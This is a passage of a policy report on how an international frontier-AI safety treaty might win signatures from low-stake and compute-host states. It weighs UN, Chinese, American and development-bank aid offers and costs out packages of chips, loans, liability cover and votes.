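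In a conversation with Guterres at the summit, Mottley backed making a frontier lab pay if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank. She also backed giving her government a "kill switch" so that it could stop using the lab's models in a crisis, and said the right to stop "has to be a condition of the sale" (allAfrica).

A country of fewer than 300,000 people would struggle to win that condition alone, because a supplier could decline the contract. A treaty could put the clause in every contract that its members sign, with almost no effect on safety and almost no cost to donors. The clause would be most useful when a ministry or bank had come to depend on a model it no longer trusted. The government would still need a fallback, since cutting off a hospital's records system in an emergency would create another emergency. Small buyers might also want a promise that neither a supplier nor its government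 will cut them off without notice.

Making labs pay would be harder, but space law has a precedent. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a satellite is liable for the damage it does on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6m, and Moscow paid C$3m in 1981. Everyone knew who had launched that satellite, but an AI agent that broke into a Bridgetown bank might leave no sign of whose model it was or who had sent it, so Barbados would need the developer's records to prove its claim. A treaty that required developers to keep and share those records would help both victims and safety inspectors.

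At the summit, Guterres asked UN members to draw up a "globally inclusive" framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to the Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country could apply them. He also described the request more modestly, as a call to "begin discussions".

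The proposal is non-binding. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described it as a framework that countries could use to build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or regulation. It would meet much of the demand for access and some of the demand for protection, without requiring Malaysia to open a data centre. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for it.

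### Freedom from restriction

Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, read out a speech that presented AI mainly as an opportunity. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," he said. He acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but said it could also transform healthcare, education, agriculture and government.

The money at stake explains some of this. Dunya News reports an IMF estimate that AI could add about 4 percent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the next decade under the right conditions. On an economy of roughly $2tn, that would be $80bn a year. If a treaty held back a tenth of the gain, the region would lose $8bn a year, more than donors have pledged to the ozone fund since 1991. Today's models may be enough for much of what Shettima listed, and the milder treaty would allow better ones after an audit. Nigeria's position is therefore compatible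 with audits but hard to reconcile with a halt.

President Javier Milei of Argentina said that giving governments control over AI innovation lets some people limit what everyone else can create. He promised not to regulate in advance, to limit the liability of companies that operate with AI agents, and to offer tax incentives. Requiring tests before a model's release is regulation in advance, so no safety treaty proposed so far would satisfy him.

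Argentina may also become a compute host. In October 2025, OpenAI and an energy company, Sur Energy, signed a letter of intent for a data centre there of up to 500 MW, as large as YTL's planned campus in Johor. Milei's terms would suit a developer seeking a compute haven, whatever his reasons for offering them. Each new customer would raise H, the income Argentina would give up by signing a binding safety regime.

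Low-stake states also disagree with one another. If an AI agent operated by a company in Buenos Aires emptied accounts in Bridgetown, Mottley would want the bank compensated, but Milei's law would limit what the company owed. A treaty could not satisfy both governments. Barbados would probably gain more from strict liability because, like most low-stake states, it has many possible victims and few AI companies.

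### Control without payment

On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched an appeal that asked for no payment to its signatories. The official list in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Eleven of the countries are European, and the others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Global Issues.

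The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross agreed capability thresholds.

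The United States and China did not sign the appeal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were also absent, though the first three later signed the Paris Call. The appeal therefore came almost entirely from states that could not carry out its main request, because the companies that would have to submit to testing are mostly American and Chinese.

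It is still the best evidence that some countries without frontier developers want control for its own sake. They may value the lower risk under a binding regime more than they mind the inspections. Fifteen of the twenty are wealthy and would be more likely to pay into an AI fund than to draw on it, so their willingness is weak evidence of what Malawi would do. But Kenya, Moldova and South Africa also signed. The text asks for scientific capacity and trusted evaluation in every region, and for a narrower gap in access to AI's benefits, but the signatories did not make their support conditional on either.

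The main reason for caution is that signing an appeal creates no obligations, so C, the cost of complying, was zero for every signatory. The hosts on the list are the most interesting cases because C would be highest for them under a treaty. Singapore and the Emirates signed at the start, while Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Saudi Arabia did not. Even the Emirates' signature falls far short of agreeing to let inspectors into the Abu Dhabi site, since the call asks UN members only to "explore" an institution capable of verification.

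The appeal may have had some influence. Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the Bridgetown summit had heeded it, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. But the summit's Call to Action is mainly about money for the global South.

### Speeches and signatures

A government's later positions do not always match the declarations it has signed. In November 2023, Nigeria and India joined the United States and China in signing the Bletchley declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Three years later, Nigeria dismissed paranoia about AI in its speech, and India did not sign the Finnish-Norwegian call. Neither broke a promise, because the declaration was not binding.

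Of the eight governments in the table, only South Africa and Türkiye signed the Finnish-Norwegian call at its launch. Erdoğan appealed for a convention the next day, which makes Türkiye the clearest example of a government asking for control both in a speech and on paper. Three days after signing, South Africa used its speech to demand a part in writing the rules. The two positions are consistent if the South African government wants oversight but does not trust others to design it.

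The Council of Europe's binding AI convention, which no African state has signed, is a firmer test. Most countries in the global South had no part in drafting it, which supports their complaint that they lack a voice. But Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in the negotiations, and only Uruguay had signed by June 2026.

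## What help is on offer now, and is it tied to safety?

DR Congo's prime minister backed a UN fund for AI capacity-building in September 2026. The UN had designed such a fund over a year earlier, but nobody had put money into it. Development banks, China, the United States and several foundations have also offered help. This help would count towards S, the side payment in the signing condition, only if it depended on a country agreeing to register chips or admit inspectors.

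### The UN's Global Fund for AI

An advisory body appointed by Guterres proposed the fund in September 2024 to "put a floor under the AI divide". The General Assembly has since created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue that the body also recommended, but not the fund (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*).

Guterres suggested ways to pay for AI capacity-building in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), and proposed starting with $1bn to $3bn. At the Delhi summit in February 2026 he named $3bn as the target, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026).

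The money would go mainly to countries in tier 0, the lowest of five levels of AI capacity. Their electricity and internet connections are unreliable and few of their officials know much about AI. In two to four years, the fund would move a first group up to tier 1. Countries in that tier typically have a national AI strategy, some computing power in a university or ministry and a few pilot projects. In 2024, 59 percent of UN members lacked a national AI strategy, as did 84 percent of the least developed countries.

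Payments to the AI fund would be voluntary, unlike rich countries' payments to the ozone fund. Governments and foundations would give most of the money. Guterres also suggested that technology platforms donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of relevant transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3bn over four years would take $1.5tn of transactions a year, so most of the big platforms would have to take part. His model was Unitaid, a health agency that has raised more than $2.5bn since 2006 through a charge on airline tickets. But that charge is compulsory in countries such as France, and a voluntary one would probably raise less.

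Another option is to copy how the vaccine alliance Gavi raises money. Donors sign legally binding pledges that last 10 to 20 years, the World Bank turns the pledges into bonds, and Gavi gets the proceeds at once. Creditors could also cancel part of a poor country's debt if it invested the same amount in AI skills and infrastructure.

The AI fund could release grants in stages as a country reached agreed milestones, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. The Global Fund has paid out more than $65bn since 2002, an annual average close to the AI fund's total target. Guterres's examples of milestones were computing infrastructure, trained professionals and a national strategy. He did not propose that recipients register chips, report accidents or join a treaty.

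Some of the spending would still make people safer. Guterres wanted it to give legislators and regulators the knowledge to write AI laws and take part in talks on standards. Many governments would need that knowledge before they could carry out a treaty.

### Larger sums for Africa

The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi in February 2026. They talk of "orchestrating" $1bn a year for a decade, according to UNDP (2026), which is different from donating it. They will study each country's economy, prepare projects for investors to finance, and bring governments and investors together. They believe the capital already exists and needs a shared focus. Some of the $10bn would therefore be money that investors might have spent in Africa anyway, and much of it would probably be loans.

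In October, the two institutions planned to start with five countries and reach twenty by the end of 2027, and they were still inviting funders to join. Split across twenty countries, $1bn a year comes to $50m each, more than sixteen times the price of the $3m safety office in the earlier example. But the partners' priority is to raise productivity, with advice for farmers in their own languages, credit tools for market traders and decision support in clinics. They have not announced any safety duty for participating countries.

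The Global AI Summit on Africa resolved in 2025 to create a $60bn fund. That July, Guterres warned that organisers had announced several AI funds without making clear where the money would come from. He added that even if the $60bn fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing from recent announcements.

The smaller programmes have clearer backers. At the time of the Bletchley summit in 2023, Britain, Canada, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced £80m for AI for Development, which supports research and policy work, starting in Africa. At the Paris summit in February 2025, France and a group of foundations and companies launched Current AI with $400m for open data and tools. Both mainly support researchers and organisations, so governments take on no treaty duties in return.

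### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has offered poorer countries a vote in an organisation of their own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

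The 37 signatories include Russia, Brazil, 13 African states, and Malaysia and Indonesia, two of the main compute hosts in Southeast Asia. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) cites an estimate by a Chinese centre for scientific exchange that they cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. About two-fifths of those people live in China.

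Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviews the agreement article by article. The agreement's purposes include making AI available to all, narrowing the AI divide and promoting safe and trustworthy AI. Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian uses. The organisation would match countries that need AI with suppliers, help with capacity-building and coordinate rules and technical standards.

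The only concrete duty Magliveras identifies is to pay annual dues. The organisation's Council will set them using the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes, which include a special class for the least developed countries, and may also consider a member's ability to pay. Any state can apply, without meeting any stated criteria. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and settle its dues. He mentions no duty to limit training runs, register chips or admit inspectors to data centres.

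Members could take on more duties later, as Magliveras thinks the organisation might produce legally binding rules without negotiating another treaty. The Council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting. If all 29 original signatories ratified, 20 would make a quorum, and 14 of those could pass a decision (Magliveras puts the number at 13). A country could therefore be outvoted on a rule, though the founding members have yet to settle much of the procedure.

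The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Two members would then be a quorum, and Magliveras warns that a single vote could carry a decision, which could happen if the other member abstained. He presumes the organisers want all the original signatories to ratify at almost the same time, but nothing guarantees they will.

WAICO collected 37 signatures in about two weeks. The Council of Europe's AI convention had been signed by 20 states and the EU after almost two years, and none of those states were African. African governments are evidently willing to sign a treaty about AI, and they may have stayed out of the European one because others wrote it and it offered them little. But the WAICO agreement is even less demanding than the European convention, so their signatures are weak evidence that they would accept inspections.

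China's capacity-building plan is modest and separate from membership. China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over the next five years, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. If 130 countries shared them equally, each would get about eight a year. At $10,000 a place, probably a high estimate for a short course, the offer would be worth $50m. Fortune (2026) reported that Xi Jinping also promised 30 countries access to a Chinese AI tool that gives early warning of dangerous weather.

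Eight places a year could make a difference to a small ministry. A country that needs one person to check chip imports and another to file reports could train both in the first year, if the courses covered those subjects.

### American packages for sale

The American AI Exports Program began in October 2025 under an order from President Trump. Companies form groups to sell a "full-stack" package, which combines chips, data storage, models, cybersecurity and applications for particular industries. By the deadline in June 2026 they had submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The U.S. Department of Commerce says American officials will present the approved packages to foreign governments and companies as a "menu".

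The American AI Exports Program is not aid, because the buyer pays. Its benefits go mainly to the sellers, who can get faster reviews of their export licences, according to *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), a memo from the American law firm Simpson Thacher. Officials may also help sellers win contracts and refer them for federal financing, according to Pillsbury, another law firm. That financing could make a package cheaper for the country buying it.

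The programme's published aims are commercial and strategic. The International Trade Administration wants the next generation of AI infrastructure around the world to use "American technology, standards, and values". According to the law firm Baker Botts, the programme excludes Chinese companies and technology, and aims partly to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. A buyer might have to accept security terms to get an export licence, as the Emirates and Saudi Arabia did.

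| Offer | Promised | Paid by late 2026 | Giver | Recipients | Safety duty for the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund for AI | $1bn–$3bn | No capital by September | Governments, foundations and companies, voluntarily | Mainly the least developed, landlocked and small island states | None proposed; grants may depend on capacity milestones |
| AI 10 Billion | $1bn a year for ten years, including private investment | No total announced | African Development Bank, UNDP and partners still to join | Five African countries, then twenty | None announced |
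| Africa AI fund | $60bn | No total announced | Public, private and philanthropic funders | African countries | None announced |
| AI for Development | £80m | Funding projects | Britain, Canada, the Gates Foundation and others | Researchers and institutions, mainly in Africa | No treaty duty |
| Current AI | $400m | No total announced | France, foundations and companies | Open data and tools | No treaty duty |
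| China's training plan | 5,000 places over five years; weather tool for 30 countries | Announced in July | China | Developing countries | None announced |
| WAICO | Cooperation and a vote | Not a grant | Members' dues and outside contributions | Any member; 37 signatories | Dues, but no frontier-safety duty |
| American AI Exports Program | Packages for sale | Not a grant | American companies, with government support | Foreign buyers | Possible security terms in export licences |

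### How far $3bn would go

Guterres said $3bn was less than 1 percent of one technology company's annual revenue. That is true of Nvidia, which reported quarterly revenue of $115.8bn on 17 November 2026. At that rate, it takes in $3bn in less than two and a half days.

The fund could buy 96,000 H100 chips at about $31,000 each, the price that Scher and colleagues give. The UN counts 92 member states as vulnerable because they are least developed countries, landlocked developing countries or small island developing states. If these states shared the chips equally, each would get about 1,040. Mills reports Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, as saying that researchers and developers in all of Africa have access to fewer than 1,000 chips of this general kind.

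This would still be a modest purchase for a frontier developer. Together, the 96,000 chips could complete three of the 90-day, 10^26 FLOP runs in the earlier calculation. The US government has already allowed two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain, to buy chips with nearly twice as much combined computing power.

Buying the chips would also use up the whole fund, leaving nothing for buildings, electricity or staff. Each country's chips would draw about 1.5 MW around the clock, in places where the power supply is often unstable. Guterres recommended a small amount of local computing power, with cloud services for the rest. If a quarter of the money went on chips, each country would own about 260. That would still be enough to bring a country under the superintelligence draft's chip register, as would hosting a regional pool.

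If the fund paid for officials instead, $3bn would cover much more. Over four years, it would give each of the 92 countries about $8m a year, more than twice the $3m cost of the safety office. The network of offices in 144 countries used as an example for an AI version of the ozone fund would cost $612m over three years, about a fifth of the target. At $750m a year, the fund would also be more than three times the size of the ozone fund's new budget.

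### What recipients agree to

These offers can mostly be seen as charity or a contest for partners, and none of those in the table makes help depend on limiting frontier training or opening a data centre to safety inspectors. They do come with other conditions. The UN's grants might depend on a national strategy, WAICO's members owe dues, and the Gulf states had to keep American chips out of Chinese hands.

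The Gulf deals come closest to an exchange. Guterres's Bridgetown proposal comes close in another way, by combining shared safety measures with help to carry them out, but it would not be binding.

The rivalry between the two powers is easiest to see in what they offer. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a Stanford University forum, specialists saw the Shanghai conference as a chance for Beijing to pitch a different model of AI development while the two countries were taking tit-for-tat measures over frontier models. Xi criticised governments that stretch the idea of national security in AI in his speech there, according to Fortune. Caixin Global (2026) places WAICO outside the UN system and links it to Beijing's ambition to lead on AI standards. SESEC compares it to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and leaves open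 whether members will adopt Chinese standards.

Competition for partners makes it hard for either the United States or China to ask for safety duties alone. Suppose Washington and Beijing each offered Kenya a package worth $40m, and Washington added inspections that would cost Kenya $5m. The American package would then be worth $35m, so Kenya would choose the Chinese one unless it thought American technology was at least $5m better. Washington would be tempted to drop the inspections, as Beijing would be if it had added them first, even if both governments wanted Kenya inspected.

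A country offered help by both sides can accept it from each and promise neither anything on safety, unless both ask for the same duties. But accepting Chinese help has not stopped governments from wanting controls. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed the WAICO agreement in July and the Finnish-Norwegian call for testing frontier models in September.

### Should help depend on a safety promise?

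The first argument against tying aid to safety rules is that poorer countries did not create the danger. Lesotho did not build the models that a treaty would control, and it would be hard to justify withholding a weather warning or a clinic's software until its government signed rules for companies in California. Most poorer countries also had no part in the existing AI initiatives. *AI investment divergence posing challenges for least developed nations* (Khan, 2026) reports that ministers at the AIM Congress, an investment conference, warned in September of colonisation through advanced technology. The United States or the European Union could easily confirm that fear by attaching its own rules to aid.

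Conditions on aid may also fail to produce the changes they require. In *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (2000), the economists David Dollar and Jakob Svensson studied economic reforms that the World Bank had supported with loans. They found that success depended on politics in the borrowing country, and found no sign that anything under the Bank's control affected the outcome. A government that accepted AI inspections only for the money might pass a law and never enforce it. The poorest governments might be unable even to pass one, and would then lose the training they needed to comply. Other countries would also be worse off, because a ministry with no testers cannot warn them about a safeguard that fails in the local language.

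Unconditional help gives a country no reason to sign. Suppose the Global Fund paid Lesotho $8m a year whether or not Lesotho signed, and a treaty office would cost $1m a year. Lesotho would still be $1m a year better off outside the treaty, so S would be zero whatever the size of the grant. Donors may also find it easier to defend spending that reduces a danger to their own citizens.

Unconditional help could still make signing cheaper. If the fund had already trained Lesotho's officials, the extra cost of a treaty office might fall from $1m to $400,000, so a later side payment could be smaller. A chip register is easier to check than an economic reform, so Dollar and Svensson's result may be too pessimistic for some AI duties.

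Both sides of this argument mostly concern countries that matter little to a ban on training. The Global Fund would focus on the poorest and smallest states, and Malaysia, Indonesia and Nigeria are in none of the three groups that make up the 92 countries. Tying the fund to a treaty would bring in many signatures from countries without large data centres, which have the best claim to unconditional help. Malaysia would gain little from a grant of $8m a year, since countries that host data centres are more interested in chips and customers.

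The ozone fund shows that conditions need not cause resentment, because only treaty members can receive its money and recipients hold half the seats on the committee that spends it. Guterres's plan would give recipients places on a steering committee alongside donors and UN bodies, but it does not promise them half. If his fund ever required a safety promise, poor countries without a guarantee of half the seats would have a reason to call the promise an imposition.

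## What could be traded for a signature without spreading danger?

None of the help on offer in late 2026 obliges a country to limit training or let safety inspectors into a data centre. A treaty that used help as a side payment would have to offer something that governments want and cannot get without signing. The help should also not make a dangerous model easier to build.

### What there is to share

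*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's benefits. Givers can share the compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods needed to build AI. They can share access to finished systems by subsidising them, cutting prices or publishing weights. They can also share the proceeds, for instance by taxing AI profits to pay for foreign aid. One proposal of this type is the Windfall Clause, under which a company promises to give away part of its profits if they pass a very high level.

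Dennis and colleagues find three kinds of motives. Some advocates want growth and better services in poorer countries, and a share of the gains for workers whose jobs AI takes over. Others want technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology on its own terms. Frontier states also have geopolitical motives, such as winning allies and customers, calming a race, or persuading other countries to follow safety standards.

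These motives lead givers and recipients to prefer different things. In their summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis note that shared resources suit countries that want self-determination, while access is easier to arrange. Money is the most flexible, but it may not give a country any part in developing AI. A government that wants independence sees reliance on a foreign supplier as a drawback, while a frontier state looking for allies may see it as an advantage. Washington would probably rather sell Kenya subscriptions than give it a cluster of chips, even if Kenya preferred the chips.

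*Sharing the AI Windfall* describes "Chips for Peace", the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe's proposal to use benefits to win commitments. A coalition of states, probably led by the United States, would regulate AI at home, promise not to spread dangerous capabilities, and share benefits that "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation". In the signing condition, S stands for those benefits and C for those burdens.

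A benefit counts towards S only if the country would otherwise go without it. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI anyway. By the time they wrote, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's open Llama models hundreds of millions of times. If Lesotho can download a model today, promising it the same model gives it no reason to sign.

### The access–danger dilemma

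Chips and open weights appeal to a government that wants independence because nobody can take them back, which also makes them the riskiest things to share. Suppose a treaty gave a country 1,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips for its clinics and universities. At 40 percent use, they could perform about 8 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, far short of the 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier examples. If the compute needed to train a given model kept falling threefold a year, then three years later the same chips could train, in 90 days, a model that would take 2 × 10^26 FLOP today.

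*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the concern that coordination becomes harder as more states acquire compute. Policymakers might also prefer to keep compute in states that can prevent its misuse. Because this capacity tends to rise with economic development, doing so would exclude most of the countries that benefit sharing is meant to help, although some poorer countries do have it.

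*Voice and Access in AI* compares several options between giving a country full access to AI and giving it none, from building models at home to structured access, in which people use a model through its developer's servers. Structured access is safer than publishing the weights, but it leaves the user dependent on the developer.

In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Oxford researchers Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) try to combine access with non-proliferation, the effort to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. They define benefit sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety". Their framework has three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and non-proliferation. A transfer that spread a dangerous capability would therefore not count as benefit sharing under their definition, even if the recipient wanted it.

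Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) presents more concrete proposals from a workshop at Oxford ("Global Majority" is its term for most of the world outside the rich West). One is a public AI infrastructure that would offer compute credits, datasets in many languages and baseline models that are cheap to run. Another is patent pools, which widened access to medicines and could do the same for AI techniques. Credits and small models are safer to share than chips and frontier models, so these proposals partly resolve the dilemma. But they also include open weights under "responsible" licences, which would not stop a criminal who has already downloaded the model from misusing it.

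*Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from T7, the group of think tanks that advises the G7, recommends public funding for lighter open models in fields such as health, justice and education. A model trained to answer farmers' questions in Twi would be of little use to someone planning an attack, but it would also do little for a government that wants frontier AI.

Another option is to ask less of these states, so that there is less to compensate. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher 2026) proposes binding rules that cover only loss of control and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. They would apply only to models trained with roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP that also showed capabilities well beyond earlier ones. The paper compares this with the rules after the 2008 financial crisis, which set shared standards for the few banks whose failure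 would endanger the global financial system and left other banks to national regulators. Under this proposal, India could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run without permission, because it falls below the threshold. Stauffacher wants the UN's scientific panel to review the threshold regularly, so states could lose some of this freedom as training methods improved.

### Comparing the offers

The table rates eight possible offers. The ratings are judgements, and the money figures come from the worked examples below.

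| Offer | Cost to the giver | Value to the recipient | Can members withhold it from non-parties? | Added danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access to restricted models | Low | High for cyber defenders | Yes | Moderate, but the developer can cut users off |
| Price discounts | Low | Low if prices fall anyway | Partly, because users can disguise their location | Low |
| Defensive cybersecurity help | Moderate | High where there is no response team | Yes, but members may suffer too | Low if the giver keeps the model |
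| Regional testing centres | $400,000 a year per state | Moderate | Partly | Low |
| Chips under monitoring | None if the recipient pays | High, especially for hosts | Yes, until delivery | High if monitoring ends |
| Cash | Equal to its value | Certain | Yes | Low, though it can buy chips |
| Liability cover | Paid by developers | $1m a year for a small state | Yes | None, apart from careless security |
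| Votes | Some control | Depends on the body's powers | Yes | Slower decisions or looser rules |

Hosted access means using a model that stays on its developer's computers. Ordinary hosted access is a weak inducement because developers want to sell it anyway. In January 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were each available in all but six to nine UN member states. Access to a model that the developer's government considers too dangerous for general sale could be a much stronger inducement.

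In June 2026, Washington showed that it can withhold such a model completely. After an export control order on 12 June, Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users. Two weeks later, more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions regained access to Mythos 5, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Washington lifted the controls on 30 June in return for security commitments from Anthropic, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). A treaty could add member governments' cybersecurity teams to a similar list of trusted users.

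iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reported the complaint that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage. A regime could help defenders and avoid most of the risk of misuse by keeping the model and sharing the results. For example, a central team could scan the software of a hospital in Accra and send the fixes without giving anyone there access to the model.

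Defensive help is among the safest things to share, but members would often be unwise to withhold it from countries that don't sign. If a bank in one of those countries has unfixed security flaws, attackers can use it to reach the banks it deals with. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States shares satellite-tracking data even with China, because a collision in orbit would harm everyone. Members should likewise send warnings about AI accidents to every country, but then the warnings won't make any country more likely to sign.

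Price discounts may not win signatures, because companies may offer them without a treaty. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of the average monthly income in low-income countries. Few people there could pay that, so OpenAI would lose little revenue by charging less. That August, it introduced a cheaper plan in India for commercial reasons. People in richer countries could also use a VPN to claim a treaty discount.

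Cash is simple to value because it is worth as much to the recipient as it costs the giver, but it is harder to raise. Only five of 31 rich donor countries met the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023. Dennis and colleagues also describe a public fund that would own shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. Its value would tend to rise as AI disrupted more jobs, which is when poorer countries would most need it. But a government that relied on the dividends would have a reason to vote against limits on the companies paying them.

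Liability cover would pay victims of cross-border AI accidents. There is a precedent in oil shipping, where companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay into international funds that compensate for spills in member states' waters, even if nobody identifies the ship. AI developers could pay a similar levy. If an agent broke into a Bridgetown bank, Barbados would not have to prove whose model it was, but it would have to show that an AI agent, not an ordinary hacker, did the damage. If a small state expected to lose $50m in such an accident once every fifty years, full cover would be worth $1m a year to it, equal to the whole cost of its treaty office. If 114 small states faced the same risk, developers would pay an average of $114m a year.

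Liability cover is one of the better offers because it spreads no capability and is easy to deny to non-parties. It could make some banks careless about security, but the fund could refuse to pay those that ignored basic precautions.

Chips are the most valuable thing to offer a host, and also the most dangerous. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes "controlled" flows of compute and algorithms to developing countries, citing the World Trade Organization's provisions on technology transfer. Rented compute is easier to control than chips in a recipient's building, because the provider can reduce or withdraw it. According to Dennis and colleagues, cloud providers could also classify customers' work to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. Controls built into the chips need much more research.

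Dennis and colleagues suggest that "sharing governance", giving developing countries a say in the rules, could be another form of benefit sharing. A vote costs donors no money, and members can easily deny it to non-parties. But hosts might use their votes to weaken inspections. Requiring separate majorities of hosts and other members, as the ozone fund does for rich and poor countries, would stop hosts from doing so alone, but it would also let them block stricter rules.

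### A package for a small state

The small state in the earlier example will sign if what it gets is worth $1m a year, the cost of its treaty office.

A state with little stake in frontier AI could promise to report on its chips once a year, disclose serious accidents and accept occasional inspections. In exchange, it would get a vote, incident warnings and help from a regional testing centre. A centre with 60 staff at $50,000 each and $3m for computing and translation would cost $6m a year, or $400,000 for each of fifteen members.

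| What the small state gains or still needs | Worth a year |
|---|---|
| The centre prepares its returns, so its own office costs less | $400,000 |
| The centre tests software that ministries plan to buy | $250,000 |
| Incident warnings, which non-parties also get | $0 |
| The vote would have to be worth | $350,000 |
| Total, equal to the original cost of the treaty office | $1,000,000 |

Some governments might pay more than $350,000 a year for a vote in a body that could set the compute threshold. A small state can easily spend that much on its mission to the UN in New York, although the mission covers every subject from fishing to war. A right to make recommendations, which is all the superintelligence draft offers, would be worth very little.

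If the vote were not enough to persuade a state to sign, a grant of up to $350,000 would make up the difference. For 114 small states, eight regional centres and full grants would cost about $88m a year, compared with $114m to pay for all their treaty offices. The regime would also get safety tests in languages that developers neglect. Alternatively, liability cover funded by developers could replace the grant, since it would be worth $500,000 a year to the state even if it paid only half of each loss.

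### A package for a compute host

To sign, the compute host needs $260m a year from side payments and avoided exclusion. In return, it would register its chips, admit inspectors and turn evaders away. Members would supply chips only to hosts that did this. If a rival supplier could save half of the host's ordinary business after exclusion, members would still have to pay the host $60m a year to make signing worthwhile. If the rival could save three-quarters, they would have to pay $160m.

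The obvious offer is more chips. At late November's price, a B300 rents for about $63,000 a year. If the operator had a fifth of that left after paying for the chip, electricity and staff, 4,800 extra chips would earn the host $60m a year. Members would spend nothing, and their chip companies would make a profit.

Members could offer investment instead of the extra chips. If their development banks lent the host $2bn for its electricity grid at three percentage points below the market rate, the host would save $60m a year in interest. The loan would add no compute, but someone would have to pay for the subsidy.

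Members could also rent the capacity that evaders left behind. Because the host already has those chips, nearly all the rent would be a gain for the host. About 950 B300s, slightly fewer than in the shared pool priced earlier for fifteen Caribbean governments, would bring in $60m a year. If donors rented that pool from a host that had signed, the same money would provide compute for poor countries and compensate the host.

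| Way to close the gap | $60m a year | $160m a year | Who pays | Effect on compute in the host country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra chips | 4,800 B300s | 12,700 B300s | The host's operators, who profit | Rises |
| Cheap loan for the grid | $2bn | $5.3bn | Lenders | None directly |
| Renting chips that evaders leave | 950 B300s | 2,500 B300s | Donors | None |

Extra chips would be the cheapest thing for members to offer, but would also add most to the danger. By the earlier calculation, completing a 10^26 run in 90 days takes about 13,000 B300s, so 12,700 would be almost enough. The $160m gap arises when a rival can supply much of what members withhold, so members would have to hand over the most chips when they had the least power to punish the host for misusing them.

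Renting the vacated chips looks safest, but Caribbean users of a pool in Malaysia would face delays, and a government that wanted its own machines might refuse to depend on someone else's. Renting is also cheap only if donors would have paid for a pool anyway. Otherwise, a loan might be easier to explain to taxpayers, since the host would repay the $2bn.

### Buying consent to a hierarchy

The small state gets tests and a vote, and the host gets chips or rent, but under both packages the most capable models still come from the United States and China. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect benefit sharing on its present course to reinforce that concentration of power. They say the notion of sharing may itself "mirror dependency" and that earlier schemes rarely corrected imbalances. For example, countries that supply genetic material for research usually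 do not get the resulting pandemic products.

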